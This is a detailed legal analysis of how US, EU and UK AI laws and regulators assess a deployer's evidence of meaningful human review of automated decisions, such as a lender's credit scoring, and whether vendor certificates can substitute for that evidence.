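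Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a defendant can sometimes escape liability if it substantially complies with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Among other things, the Act forbids companies to use AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require a private lender to have people review loan decisions. The Act's text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, sets a penalty of between $80,000 and $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot put right.

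Lawyers disagree about how far this defence goes. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists compliance with a framework as a defence in its own right. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says the company must also have discovered the violation through a risk review. The statute's wording supports this narrower reading, because the framework clause appears in a list of ways a defendant discovers a violation. The list also includes feedback, testing and following state guidelines.

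On the narrower reading, the lender would need an internal review that had found the problem, and records to prove it. As the defendant, the lender must also comply with the framework itself, so the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not be enough, even if the standard counts as a recognised framework. A lender that followed the standard and kept good records of its own checks would be much better placed.

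The Texas act also presumes that every defendant, with or without a certificate, used reasonable care unless someone shows otherwise. The practical value of this presumption is hard to judge because the act's main prohibitions depend on intent, not carelessness.

Colorado has dropped a legal defence for companies that followed a recognised framework and found and corrected their own violations. The defence was part of the state's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. GLACIS (2026), which follows state AI laws, still considers it sound practice to follow the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but notes that doing so is no longer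 a statutory defence in Colorado.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), concentrates on what the deployer does. If an automated system materially influenced a lender's decision to refuse a loan, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand that output. The vendor's documents can help with this last requirement, because the vendor must supply instructions and describe known limitations. The other requirements depend on the lender, which must also keep records to demonstrate compliance.

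Complying fully with the Colorado law is no defence under other laws, such as those against discrimination. The lender might therefore ask the vendor to promise in their contract to pay any damages. But the Colorado law makes such a promise void where it would protect the lender from liability for discrimination that results from its own acts or omissions. A court has to decide how much of the fault lies with the vendor and how much with the lender. If the vendor's system scored applicants fairly and the lender's reviewers overruled it only for applicants of one ethnic group, the lender could not make the vendor pay the damages.

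Texas and Colorado both make concessions to firms that other laws already regulate, much as the EU does for monitoring by banks. In Texas, a federally insured financial institution counts as complying with the ban on intentional discrimination if it complies with all state and federal banking laws. In Colorado, an insurer subject to the state's special rules on insurers' algorithms counts as complying with the new law in its insurance business. A bank or insurer that uses these concessions must still satisfy its own regulator, which a vendor's certificate does not do.

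Some proposals would give legal protection to certified AI developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers of the most advanced AI. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 (2025) would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage.

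These proposals concern the developer's liability, so they would not help the lender prove anything about its reviewers. They might even leave the lender more exposed to lawsuits, because if a person harmed by an AI system cannot recover damages from its certified developer, the company that used the system may be the only one left to sue.

### Whether a certificate should replace internal evidence

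Legislators could go further and let a vendor certificate replace some of the deployer's own evidence. The usual reasons for doing so are cost, expertise and consistency, and they are stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

The cost of testing matters most to small organisations. For example, a lender with two employees and 200 loan applications a month might spend more on testing its scoring model for accuracy and bias than it earns from the loans. A vendor with 300 such customers can test the model once and share the result. Making every customer repeat the work would be wasteful, and the small lenders would probably do it badly.

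A certificate saves much less on evidence of human review, because most of the expense is the review itself. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds writing down a reason for each decision, the small lender needs a little over an hour a month. The larger lender, with 12,000 recommendations, needs about 67 hours, or roughly a tenth of its four reviewers' working time. That is a significant amount of time, but a certificate could save it only by allowing the lender to keep no record of reasons. The small lender may find it harder to design a procedure. The vendor can help with this by providing templates and instructions, as the Colorado law already partly requires, without anyone treating those documents as proof that a review took place.

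The argument from expertise also holds for the product itself. *Null Compliance* describes how New York employers are responsible for audits although they and the auditors they hire usually lack access to the vendor's training data and the inner workings of its software. The vendor can give an auditor that access. But it has no special knowledge of whether the lender's employees were tired on a particular afternoon, or whether their manager had told them to stop rejecting recommendations.

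If one auditor tests a product for everyone, the results are consistent, so customers can compare the product with its competitors and a regulator does not have to read 300 reports that use different methods. Pooled data can also reveal a bias that no small customer could detect alone, but they can hide what happens at a single customer.

A bias audit might cover 50 employers, each with 20 male and 20 female applicants. At 49 of them, the tool selects half the men and half the women. At the remaining employer, which uses different settings for a different kind of job, it selects ten men and two women. The impact ratio for women there is 0.2, a severe disparity, but across all 50 employers it is 0.98. The New York rules would let that employer rely on the pooled audit, because it contributed its data and the department does not require participating companies to have hired for the same type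 of position.

The main argument against accepting a vendor certificate in place of the deployer's own records is that the certifier never sees the deployer's reviewers. This is true of every document in the lender's folder, but a vendor that runs its system in the cloud may be able to see how long each customer's reviewers keep a file open and how often they reject a recommendation. It could put those figures in a monthly report, and an outside auditor could check them. A supervisor would learn far more about the lender's reviews in March from such a report than from a declaration of conformity.

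It would also be evidence about the lender's conduct, although it came from the vendor's computers, so it would support the lender's internal records but not replace them. The vendor would also have a commercial conflict of interest, because it might lose customers if it told regulators that they were approving loans after four seconds.

New York's experience is limited evidence against substitution, because the city's department rarely checked whether employers complied and employers could decide for themselves that the law did not apply to them. Either problem could also have made a law that relied entirely on internal records ineffective. The experience does suggest that certificates work badly when organisations are allowed to withhold unfavourable ones, because the published results are then better than the results overall.

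Legislators therefore have a reasonable case for letting small deployers rely on a vendor's evidence about accuracy, bias and whether people can oversee the system at all. A certificate for the credit-scoring system could spare the lender from retesting the model, if it covered the version the lender used and the kind of loan it offered. The case for relying on the vendor is poor when the evidence concerns the lender's own reviewers, because the lender already has most of the relevant information and would save little by not recording it.

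## What regulators can ask a deployer to produce

If a regulator doubts the lender's account of March, it can order the lender to hand over evidence. Most regulators can demand almost any relevant document, but this power is less useful when nobody wrote one. A regulator can ask for a reviewer's reasons for approving a loan, but if the reviewer noted none, it will get nothing or the reviewer's memory of a decision made several months earlier. The evidence a lender can produce therefore depends largely on the rules and guidance it had beforehand about what to record.

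### Market surveillance under the AI Act

Article 26(12) of the AI Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to cooperate with the authorities in any action they take on that system under the Act, but does not specify which documents the deployer must produce. The authorities' powers come mainly from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a law for policing products such as toys and power tools. Article 74 of the AI Act applies that law to AI systems and extends its references to "economic operators", such as manufacturers and importers, to everyone the AI Act covers, including deployers.

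A market surveillance authority can require relevant documents and data in any format, enter business premises and inspect without notice. Once the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring in December 2027, inspectors could in principle arrive unannounced at the lender's office and ask for last month's review records.

The Act requires some of the records that regulators want. The lender must notify the authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment, and must keep the event logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act does not expressly require the lender to record why a reviewer agreed with a recommendation or to count how often reviewers disagreed.

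The six-month minimum is short for this purpose. If the lender deleted its logs as soon as it was allowed to, those from the first week of March 2028 would be gone by the second week of September. An authority following up a complaint in October would have no automatic record to check against the reviewers' own notes. Financial record-keeping rules may require a bank to keep its logs for longer.

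The Act directs requests about the product mainly to the vendor. As the provider, the vendor must give market surveillance authorities full access to its documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system, where they need it. An authority can also obtain the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. A lender that answers a request with the vendor's declaration of conformity therefore gives the authority a document it could get from the vendor, and no information about the lender's own reviewers.

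The national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for a bank's credit scoring. The same bank's recruitment software may come under a different authority, because hiring staff is not a financial service. An organisation that gives either authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. The lender should therefore check its records before it states that employees reviewed all 12,000 recommendations.

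Article 77 also gives access to documents to authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body investigating why a lender refuses more women than men. Under the article as amended in 2026, they send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. They can request material created or maintained under the AI Act. This clearly includes the impact assessment and the event logs. It is less clear whether it includes notes that a reviewer chose to write, since the Act does not mention them.

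If the documents are not enough to establish whether there was an infringement, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test could show that the model gives women lower scores, but the equality body would still need the lender's records to find out whether the reviewers corrected those scores or made the disparity worse.

### Orders from data protection authorities

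Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can already order a controller to provide any information it needs for its tasks. It can also carry out audits, obtain access to personal data and, subject to procedural law, enter premises. A controller that denies access can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This power is wider than the one in Article 77 because it also covers documents that no law required the lender to create. The authority could ask how many of March's recommendations the reviewers rejected, how long each file stayed open and who set the reviewers' targets. The lender might have to calculate some of the answers from its logs. The authority would probably also want the register of processing activities, the contract with the vendor and the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for certain high-risk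 processing.

An authority can send the same kind of order to a vendor that processes applicants' data on the lender's behalf, and then compare the two records of the same event. If the lender's file shows a careful review at 15:10 but the vendor's server shows that nobody opened the application that day, the lender would need to explain the discrepancy.

The lender can properly use the vendor's documents to answer part of such a request. Under Article 28, a vendor acting as a processor must allow audits and give the lender the information needed to show that the vendor meets its own obligations. A SOC 2 report may be adequate for a question about security, but not for one about whether a reviewer meaningfully took part in a refusal.

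### Proof of review for AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required deployers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Certain law enforcement uses are also exempt.

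This rule doesn't apply to the lender's credit scores, but it may apply to text on its website. Suppose the lender's communications team uses AI to write an article on how new mortgage rules will affect first-time buyers. The article probably needs either a label or a proper review, because guidelines issued by the European Commission (2026) in July 2026 count economic and financial developments among matters of public interest. The guidelines give the example of AI-manipulated corporate reports with information for investors. The rule generally doesn't cover ordinary advertisements, product descriptions or texts that circulate only within the organisation.

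The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance of the text by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and exercises that control in practice. Several things do not count:

- correcting only spelling or grammar;
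- having an editorial policy, without more;
- having another AI system review the text;
- giving a cursory approval without engaging with the substance.

The lender would have to label the mortgage article if its communications manager corrected two commas and published it. The lender could probably leave the label off if a mortgage specialist checked the article against the new rules and corrected a wrong date, provided that someone also held editorial responsibility.

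An organisation also loses the exception if AI makes a substantive change after the review, for instance if the lender approves an article on Monday and has an AI tool shorten it on Tuesday. The guidelines do not prescribe a form of record for each text. But an organisation that relies on the exception would be wise to keep the approved version, with the reviewer's name and the facts they checked, so that it can show that the published text is the one the reviewer approved.

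Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or function to be easy for the public to find, for example in a website's legal information. This part of the proof is simple to produce, and an authority can check it without asking anyone, but it does not show that anybody read the article.

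Deployers can also demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice. According to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026), signatories commit to appropriate policies for human review or editorial control before publication, and to making someone editorially responsible. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the part for deployers also encourages compliance documentation, staff training, ways to deal with missing or wrong labels, and cooperation with the authorities. Slaughter and May (2026) point out that the code uses "will" for measures that are mandatory for signatories, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones.

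Under the Commission's guidelines, a review policy alone is not enough evidence for the exception. A signatory could have an excellent policy that nobody followed for the mortgage article. Garina and the law firm Slaughter and May both caution that adhering to the code does not guarantee compliance.

Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* mainly affects how an authority conducts its enquiry. According to the Commission's page on the code, enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to it. Signatories get this benefit only if the code is assessed as adequate. Under the guidelines, other organisations are expected to explain how their own measures achieve compliance, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information. Authorities can treat commitments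 carried out under the code as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small and medium-sized firms.

In *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, Angene (2026) stresses that the labelling duty is mandatory, even though the guidelines are not binding and the code is voluntary. Angene also reports that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has launched tools that let individuals and businesses report suspected breaches. A competitor or an annoyed reader could therefore prompt an enquiry into the mortgage article.

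The lender could not answer that enquiry with any document from the writing tool's vendor. The vendor must separately add machine-readable marks to the tool's output, but proof that it did so would not show that the lender reviewed anything. The marks might even make the lender's position harder by revealing that an unlabelled article came from an AI system and prompting the authority to ask who checked it.

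### The UK data protection authority

A UK lender answers to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK GDPR. The ICO can require information, carry out compulsory assessments and inspect premises. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it can also compel an organisation to produce specified documents or arrange an expert report on a particular matter, and it can summon employees to an interview if it suspects a breach. In an interview, it could ask the lender's four reviewers how they worked in March, though the review records would probably be more reliable than their memories.

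The ICO has also published an audit toolkit for AI, which organisations can use to test their own arrangements. Its recommendations are not legal duties, but they show what an ICO auditor is likely to look for. The ICO's *Human review* page lists, among other things:

- a log of the decisions in which a reviewer overrode the AI, with the reasons;
- a test plan with sampling methods, sample sizes, target accuracy and acceptable error rates;
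- reports of the test results to senior management;
- qualified and trained reviewers with a manageable caseload;
- job descriptions and reporting lines that show the reviewers' independence and their influence on senior decisions.

An override log alone leaves out most of the reviewers' work. If the four employees rejected 240 of March's 12,000 recommendations, the log would have 240 entries and nothing about the other 11,760 cases. Elsewhere on the page, the ICO recommends a broader log of human review decisions, including the considerations behind the final decision. A lender that kept only the override log could prove that its reviewers sometimes disagreed with the system, but not that they had thought about the applications on which they agreed.

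The toolkit sets no maximum caseload. The lender could try to defend 150 files a day, but it would need a reason to think that three minutes per file is enough. Timings from a trial would help, as would an error rate lower than that of its old manual process, but a staffing chart would show only how many people it employed.

The ICO also wants providers and deployers to maintain separate human review processes. The vendor's employees may check the model's output for general faults, and the lender's may check individual applications, but one set of reviews does not replace the other. If the lender pays an outside company to do the reviews, the ICO expects the lender to check that they take place at the right stages and as directed, which an invoice does not show.

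The vendor's papers are more useful for the toolkit's separate page on contracts and third parties. UK and EU data protection law both require a written contract with a vendor that processes personal data for the lender. In both jurisdictions, the vendor's audit reports and questionnaire answers can help the lender justify its choice of vendor. The lender should also record its assessment of these documents, since an unread report is poor evidence of a careful choice.

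The 2025 Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the *Human review* page still cites, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new rules allow more decisions "based solely on automated processing", meaning those taken without meaningful human involvement, with special restrictions where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The organisation must provide safeguards by informing people about the decision and letting them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

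A UK lender can therefore either show that its employees were meaningfully involved in all 12,000 decisions, or accept that the decisions were automated and show that the safeguards worked. If 90 applicants asked for a human to intervene, a lender with four hurried reviewers might find it easier to prove, with careful records, that it handled those 90 cases well than that it gave all 12,000 proper attention. But under the second option it would have to tell applicants plainly that the decisions were automated.

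### The UK financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, can require a firm to hand over information and documents. It can also order an independent expert's report at the firm's expense. It has chosen not to write special rules for AI, so it asks about firms' use of AI under existing rules.

Firms have complained that they do not know how those rules apply to AI, and a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects good and poor practices from its supervision, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three main areas: governance and accountability, operational resilience, and the Consumer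 Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

The examples of good and poor practice do not add binding duties, but Latham & Watkins expect closer scrutiny. They advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, says in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication sheds little light on what the regulator expects. Examples can help a firm recognise bad practice without showing how much evidence of good practice is enough.

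In an October publication, the FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). In November, it reminded firms using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting regulatory obligations (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA warning on agentic AI*).

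UK financial firms must prepare a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, which the FCA can use to find out, for example, who was in charge of lending in March. If something went wrong, the regulator can ask what reasonable steps that manager took to prevent it. The manager might point to monthly reports on overrides, a decision to hire a fifth reviewer, or minutes of a meeting about complaints. A vendor certificate could help show that the manager chose the product with care, but the certificate alone would not be enough if the manager never asked how the reviewers were doing.

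### American insurance regulators

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and more than twenty states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin is guidance, but it explains how regulators will use their binding powers to examine insurers.

Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems. An examiner may ask to see the programme, and may ask about the insurer's inventory of models and its testing for errors and unfair discrimination. For a vendor's system, the examiner may also ask about the insurer's checks on the vendor, the contract, and any audits the insurer carried out to confirm that the vendor was complying. The contract should, where appropriate, give the insurer audit rights and require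 the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

The bulletin treats human involvement as one factor in deciding how strict an insurer's controls need to be. An insurer might reasonably have lighter controls for a tool that sorts claims for experienced adjusters than for one that rejects claims by itself. It should expect the examiner to ask whether the adjusters really decide the claims, because the case for lighter controls depends on that.

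The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that gives examiners a common way to ask about AI. It covers how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that use, details of its high-risk systems, and the data those systems take in. A dozen states agreed to pilot it in 2026. The questionnaires have no legal force of their own, but an insurer could not safely ignore one sent as part of an examination.

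New York's financial regulator is stricter about vendors. Its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024, on AI and outside consumer data in insurance underwriting and pricing, bars insurers from relying solely on a vendor's claim that its product does not discriminate, or on a vendor's secret method of checking. The insurer must understand the tool and satisfy itself that using it complies with the law.

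An insurer in New York should be ready to produce an up-to-date inventory of its AI systems, including recently retired ones, with descriptions of how each one works and how the insurer tracks changes and tests the results. If the vendor of a pricing model sends a certificate with the words "independently verified as fair", the insurer can keep it on file and ask what the verifier tested. But the insurer must also assess how the model affects its own customers, who may differ from the people in the vendor's data.

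The circular is guidance too, though it interprets insurance and anti-discrimination laws that bind insurers. It covers testing models more fully than recording individual reviews, so an insurer could follow it and still be unable to show what an underwriter thought about a particular application.

### American bank supervisors

US bank examiners have wide access to a bank's records, and guidance describes what they are likely to want. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers the development, validation and monitoring of models and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to conventional credit-scoring models but not to generative or agentic AI.

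Validation mainly checks whether a model is sound and suits the bank's purpose. An examiner might ask for the bank's model inventory, the validation report and later comparisons of predicted with actual defaults. The vendor's test results are useful evidence, and a bank may have little else if the vendor will not disclose how the model works. The bank still has to judge whether the model suits its own borrowers, because a model that a vendor validated on credit card customers in Florida may do badly with farm loans in Iowa.

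Guidance on third parties issued in June 2023 covers how banks choose and supervise vendors. A bank can use certificates and reports such as a SOC 2 when it investigates a vendor, but should consider whether they cover the service it is buying. Using a vendor does not reduce the bank's responsibility. Under the Bank Service Company Act, federal agencies can examine certain services that a vendor performs for a bank, so they do not have to rely on what the vendor has told the bank.

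The most useful American rule about individual decisions is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is much older than these documents. A lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It must normally keep the application, the information it used and any written statement of reasons for 25 months. These duties are binding, and a supervisor can ask for the file.

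A vendor's system can generate a list of reasons for a low score. If the score was good but a reviewer refused the loan for other reasons, the lender must give the reviewer's reasons. The file can therefore preserve some evidence of human judgement for some decisions. If a reviewer approves a bad loan without opening the application, the lender has no refusal to explain, and Regulation B does not require it to record why the reviewer agreed.

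### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy regulator has written a definition of human involvement into binding regulations. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring, must comply with the new duties by 1 January 2027. The duties apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. Human involvement keeps a decision outside them only if the reviewer:

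- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An employer that relies on this definition should be able to prove each part. Training records may show that a recruiter knew how to read the scores, and an internal policy may show that the recruiter could reject them. The employer will need evidence from the hiring decision itself to show that the recruiter analysed the output and the other information. The vendor's manual can support only the first part, and only if the recruiter read it.

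If the employer cannot meet the definition, it must give notice, let people request information about how the technology reached a decision and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. It must also prepare a risk assessment and produce it within 30 days if the regulator or the state's attorney general asks for it. The vendor must give the employer the facts needed for this assessment. The employer still has to explain how it uses the output, so resubmitting the vendor's own assessment is not enough.

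The rules list lending among the significant decisions, but they may not apply to most of an American lender's loan files. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and that Act covers much of what people put on a consumer loan application. No such exemption applies when the same lender recruits loan officers.

Recruitment also comes under regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025. They require employers in California to keep personnel records, including data from automated decision systems, for four years. An employer that stores its scores on a vendor's server should therefore ensure it can still retrieve them after the contract ends.

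### The requests side by side

The table sorts the requests by the kind of evidence sought and by their legal force. A regulator with general investigative powers, such as a data protection authority under Article 58 of the GDPR, can ask for material in any row.

| Kind of evidence | Binding rules | Guidance | Voluntary codes and regulators' tools | Would a vendor's document do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
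| Governance documents | AI Act impact assessment (credit scoring: from December 2027); GDPR register; UK statements of responsibilities; California risk assessment | NAIC bulletin: written AI programme; New York circular and US model guidance: inventory | EU code of practice: review policy; NAIC evaluation tool: governance questions | Only for facts about the product |
| Staffing and training | AI Act duty to assign competent people (credit scoring: from December 2027); California test of reviewers' knowledge and authority | European Commission guidelines on AI-written text: reviewers with relevant knowledge | ICO toolkit: qualifications, training, caseload, reporting lines | No, though its training material may help |
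| Case records | AI Act event logs, at least six months (credit scoring: from December 2027); Regulation B files, 25 months; California hiring data, four years | European Commission guidelines: substantive review of each text that relies on the exception | ICO toolkit: override log and log of review decisions | No, though the vendor may hold the event logs |
| Performance statistics | GDPR orders for any information the authority requires | New York circular: tests for discrimination; US model guidance: validation and monitoring | ICO toolkit: test plan, sample sizes, error rates | For the product's test results, but not for the reviewers' performance |
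| Vendor material | GDPR contract with a vendor that processes personal data; AI Act instructions for use (credit scoring: from December 2027) | NAIC bulletin, New York circular and US third-party guidance: checks on vendors, contracts, audit rights | ICO toolkit: checks on outsourced review | Yes, together with the deployer's own assessment of it |

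## What a record of human review must contain

If a lender's system recommends refusing a loan at 10:42 and the lender's computer sends the refusal letter at 10:49, an event log could record both events to the millisecond without showing whether anyone looked at the application in between. That information belongs in the review record, which the lender has to arrange for someone to make.

### What the automatic log has to capture

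Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says the logged events should help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor how the system operates. A reviewer's decision could count as such an event, since a sudden rise in rejected recommendations may mean that a model has started to go wrong. But the article does not mention reviewers' decisions in general, so a vendor could build a log of only inputs, scores and error messages and reasonably argue that it had complied.

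Remote biometric identification systems are the exception. Article 12(3) requires their logs to include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately, but the log only has to identify them, so it could look the same whether both people compared the faces or one did and the other just added their name.

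The 2026 amendments did not change these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending regulation, contains no changes to Articles 12 to 16 or Article 26.

AESIA's *Records guide* (2025) is non-binding but goes further than the Act. For a system that helps an employer decide whom to promote, the Spanish agency suggests recording who took each action, the assessors' scores, comments and notes, and the justification for the final decision. Its example for human oversight, an automatic insulin system, is less detailed. The suggested record includes doses, glucose levels, alerts and any change the doctor makes to the prescribed dose. If a doctor checked the doses for a month and rightly changed nothing, the record might not show that the checks took place.

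*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways logs fall short of the Act. It lists the operator's ID as a mandatory field, along with the system's ID, the time, the input, the output and any risk flags. For most systems this list is an interpretation of the Act, because Article 12 prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Including the operator's ID is sensible, since a log without it can hardly corroborate a claim that a particular person reviewed a case.

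### How long the records last

The AI Act requires whoever controls a system's event logs to keep them for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19 places this duty on the provider and Article 26(6) places it on the deployer, each for the logs under its control. If the lender runs the scoring system on its own servers, it is probably responsible for the logs. If the vendor runs it in the cloud, the duty may fall on the vendor alone, and the lender will need a contract that gives it copies.

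Six months is much shorter than the 25 months for American credit files or the four years for Californian hiring data, and complaints can arrive even later. An American borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a British one can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service within six years of the event. Article 86 of the AI Act, which lets people ask a deployer to explain certain decisions, sets no deadline for asking. A lender that deleted its logs after six months might therefore struggle to argue that this period suited a credit-scoring system.

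The six-month minimum applies only to event logs, so a lender could keep its reviewers' notes for years after deleting the logs that might corroborate them.

The GDPR, however, forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. The lender should probably choose one period for both kinds of record, based on the complaint deadlines it faces, and record its reasons. AESIA advises organisations to authorise and document every deletion, and to keep records involved in legal proceedings until someone authorises their destruction.

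### One case, filled in

The table shows an invented review record for another of the lender's applications on 12 March. No law prescribes exactly these fields, but together they would let someone who has never visited the lender reconstruct most of what happened.

| Field | Entry | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 7714: €8,000 over four years | To connect the review to the person who complains |
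| System version | Scoring model 3.2, reviewer screen 1.8 | To rerun the same model or look up its known faults |
| Recommendation | Refuse: score 512, with 560 needed | To see what the reviewer accepted or rejected |
| Material on the screen | Saved copy: score; main reason (debt payments are 47% of income); stated income of €1,900 a month; two payslips, both opened | To judge whether the reviewer could have noticed an error |
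| Reviewer and authority | Credit officer 3, who on that date could approve up to €15,000 against a recommendation | To check that the reviewer could change the outcome |
| Times | Opened 14:05:10, closed 14:12:40 | To compare with the event log and the officer's other cases |
| Decision | Approve, rejecting the recommendation | To compare with what the applicant received |
| Reasons | "Payslips show €2,900 a month, not €1,900. Debt payments of €893 are 31% of that." | To test the reasoning against the documents |
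| Later changes | 13 March, 09:20: team leader cut the loan to €6,000 under the limit for new customers; original entry kept | To see whether somebody else altered the decision |

The software can fill in most of the record. The officer supplies only the decision and two short sentences of reasons, so completing it takes far less time than the number of fields suggests.

The copy of the screen is the entry the lender would find hardest to recover later. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* distinguishes durable fields from states that exist only at the moment of the decision, which nobody can reconstruct unless the system captured them then. If the record contained a link to the application instead of a saved copy, an investigator who followed it in November would find the corrected income of €2,900 and wonder why the system had recommended a refusal. The officer's authority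 would also be hard to establish later, because by November the officer may have a new job and a different lending limit.

The record needs reasons just as much when the reviewer agrees with the system. If officer 3 had confirmed the refusal and typed "agree", an outsider would learn nothing beyond what was already in the decision field. "Payslips match stated income, no other income found" is hardly longer, and someone can check it against the file.

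*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. An outsider could then see whether the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind. For a lender, this would take much more work than writing an extra sentence, because loan officers would have to assess every application from scratch.

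Reviewers also edit outputs, and a choice between "approve" and "reject" captures those edits poorly. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a format that records the original output, the changes, the result, the reviewer, the rationale, the relevant policies and the time. It includes a marker for whether the reviewer reworded the same decision or substituted a different one. Without that marker, the record of an officer shortening a refusal letter would have the same structure as the record of an officer turning it into an approval.

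*Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues for a single record, made when the decision is issued, that a reader can understand without assembling anything else. Its own cases concern things such as an image or a registry entry, but the argument seems stronger for loans. If the lender leaves the facts about a decision in the systems where they arose and collects them only when somebody asks, the personnel department may have deleted the officer's file and the vendor may have retired version 3.2 by the time a complaint arrives. A single record does put more personal data in one place, and exact timings can easily be used to monitor the officers, so the lender should also limit who can open it.

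### Why a complete log can fail to answer the legal question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, sets out a test for whether a record is enough to answer a legal question. The question must be a yes-or-no question about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. The record is enough only if some procedure could reliably derive the true answer from its content. No procedure can do this if two different histories would leave identical records but the true answer is yes in one and no in the other.

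The refusal letter of 10:49 is such a case, because it could have been sent in either of two ways. In the first, an officer with the authority to stop the letter had the application open for five minutes before it went out. In the second, the lender's computer sends every refusal after seven minutes, and nobody can stop it. A log that records only the recommendation and the letter for this application would be the same either way, however accurate its times and however many other events it holds.

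Under Janssen's "evidentiary-adequacy criterion", the record needs a "typing", which connects the events to the relevant legal category. It also needs the relation on which the answer depends, such as authority, timing or the source of a piece of information.

A log may show that someone sent a file. It establishes that protected data left the organisation only if it also shows that the file contained protected data and that the recipient was outside the organisation. Similarly, a record establishes that a person could intervene only if it shows that the person had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to use it.

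By this test, the record for application 7714 must also show when the decision took effect. The table shows the officer's authority and how long they spent on the file, but if the lender had already sent a letter at 14:00, the review came too late to affect the decision.

Janssen limits the criterion to findings about specific events and excludes evaluative matters such as fairness. This limit matters to the lender because whether a person's involvement was "meaningful" under data protection law is partly an evaluative question. A good record can establish who had authority, what was on the screen and when the decision took effect, but the regulator still has to judge whether the involvement was meaningful.

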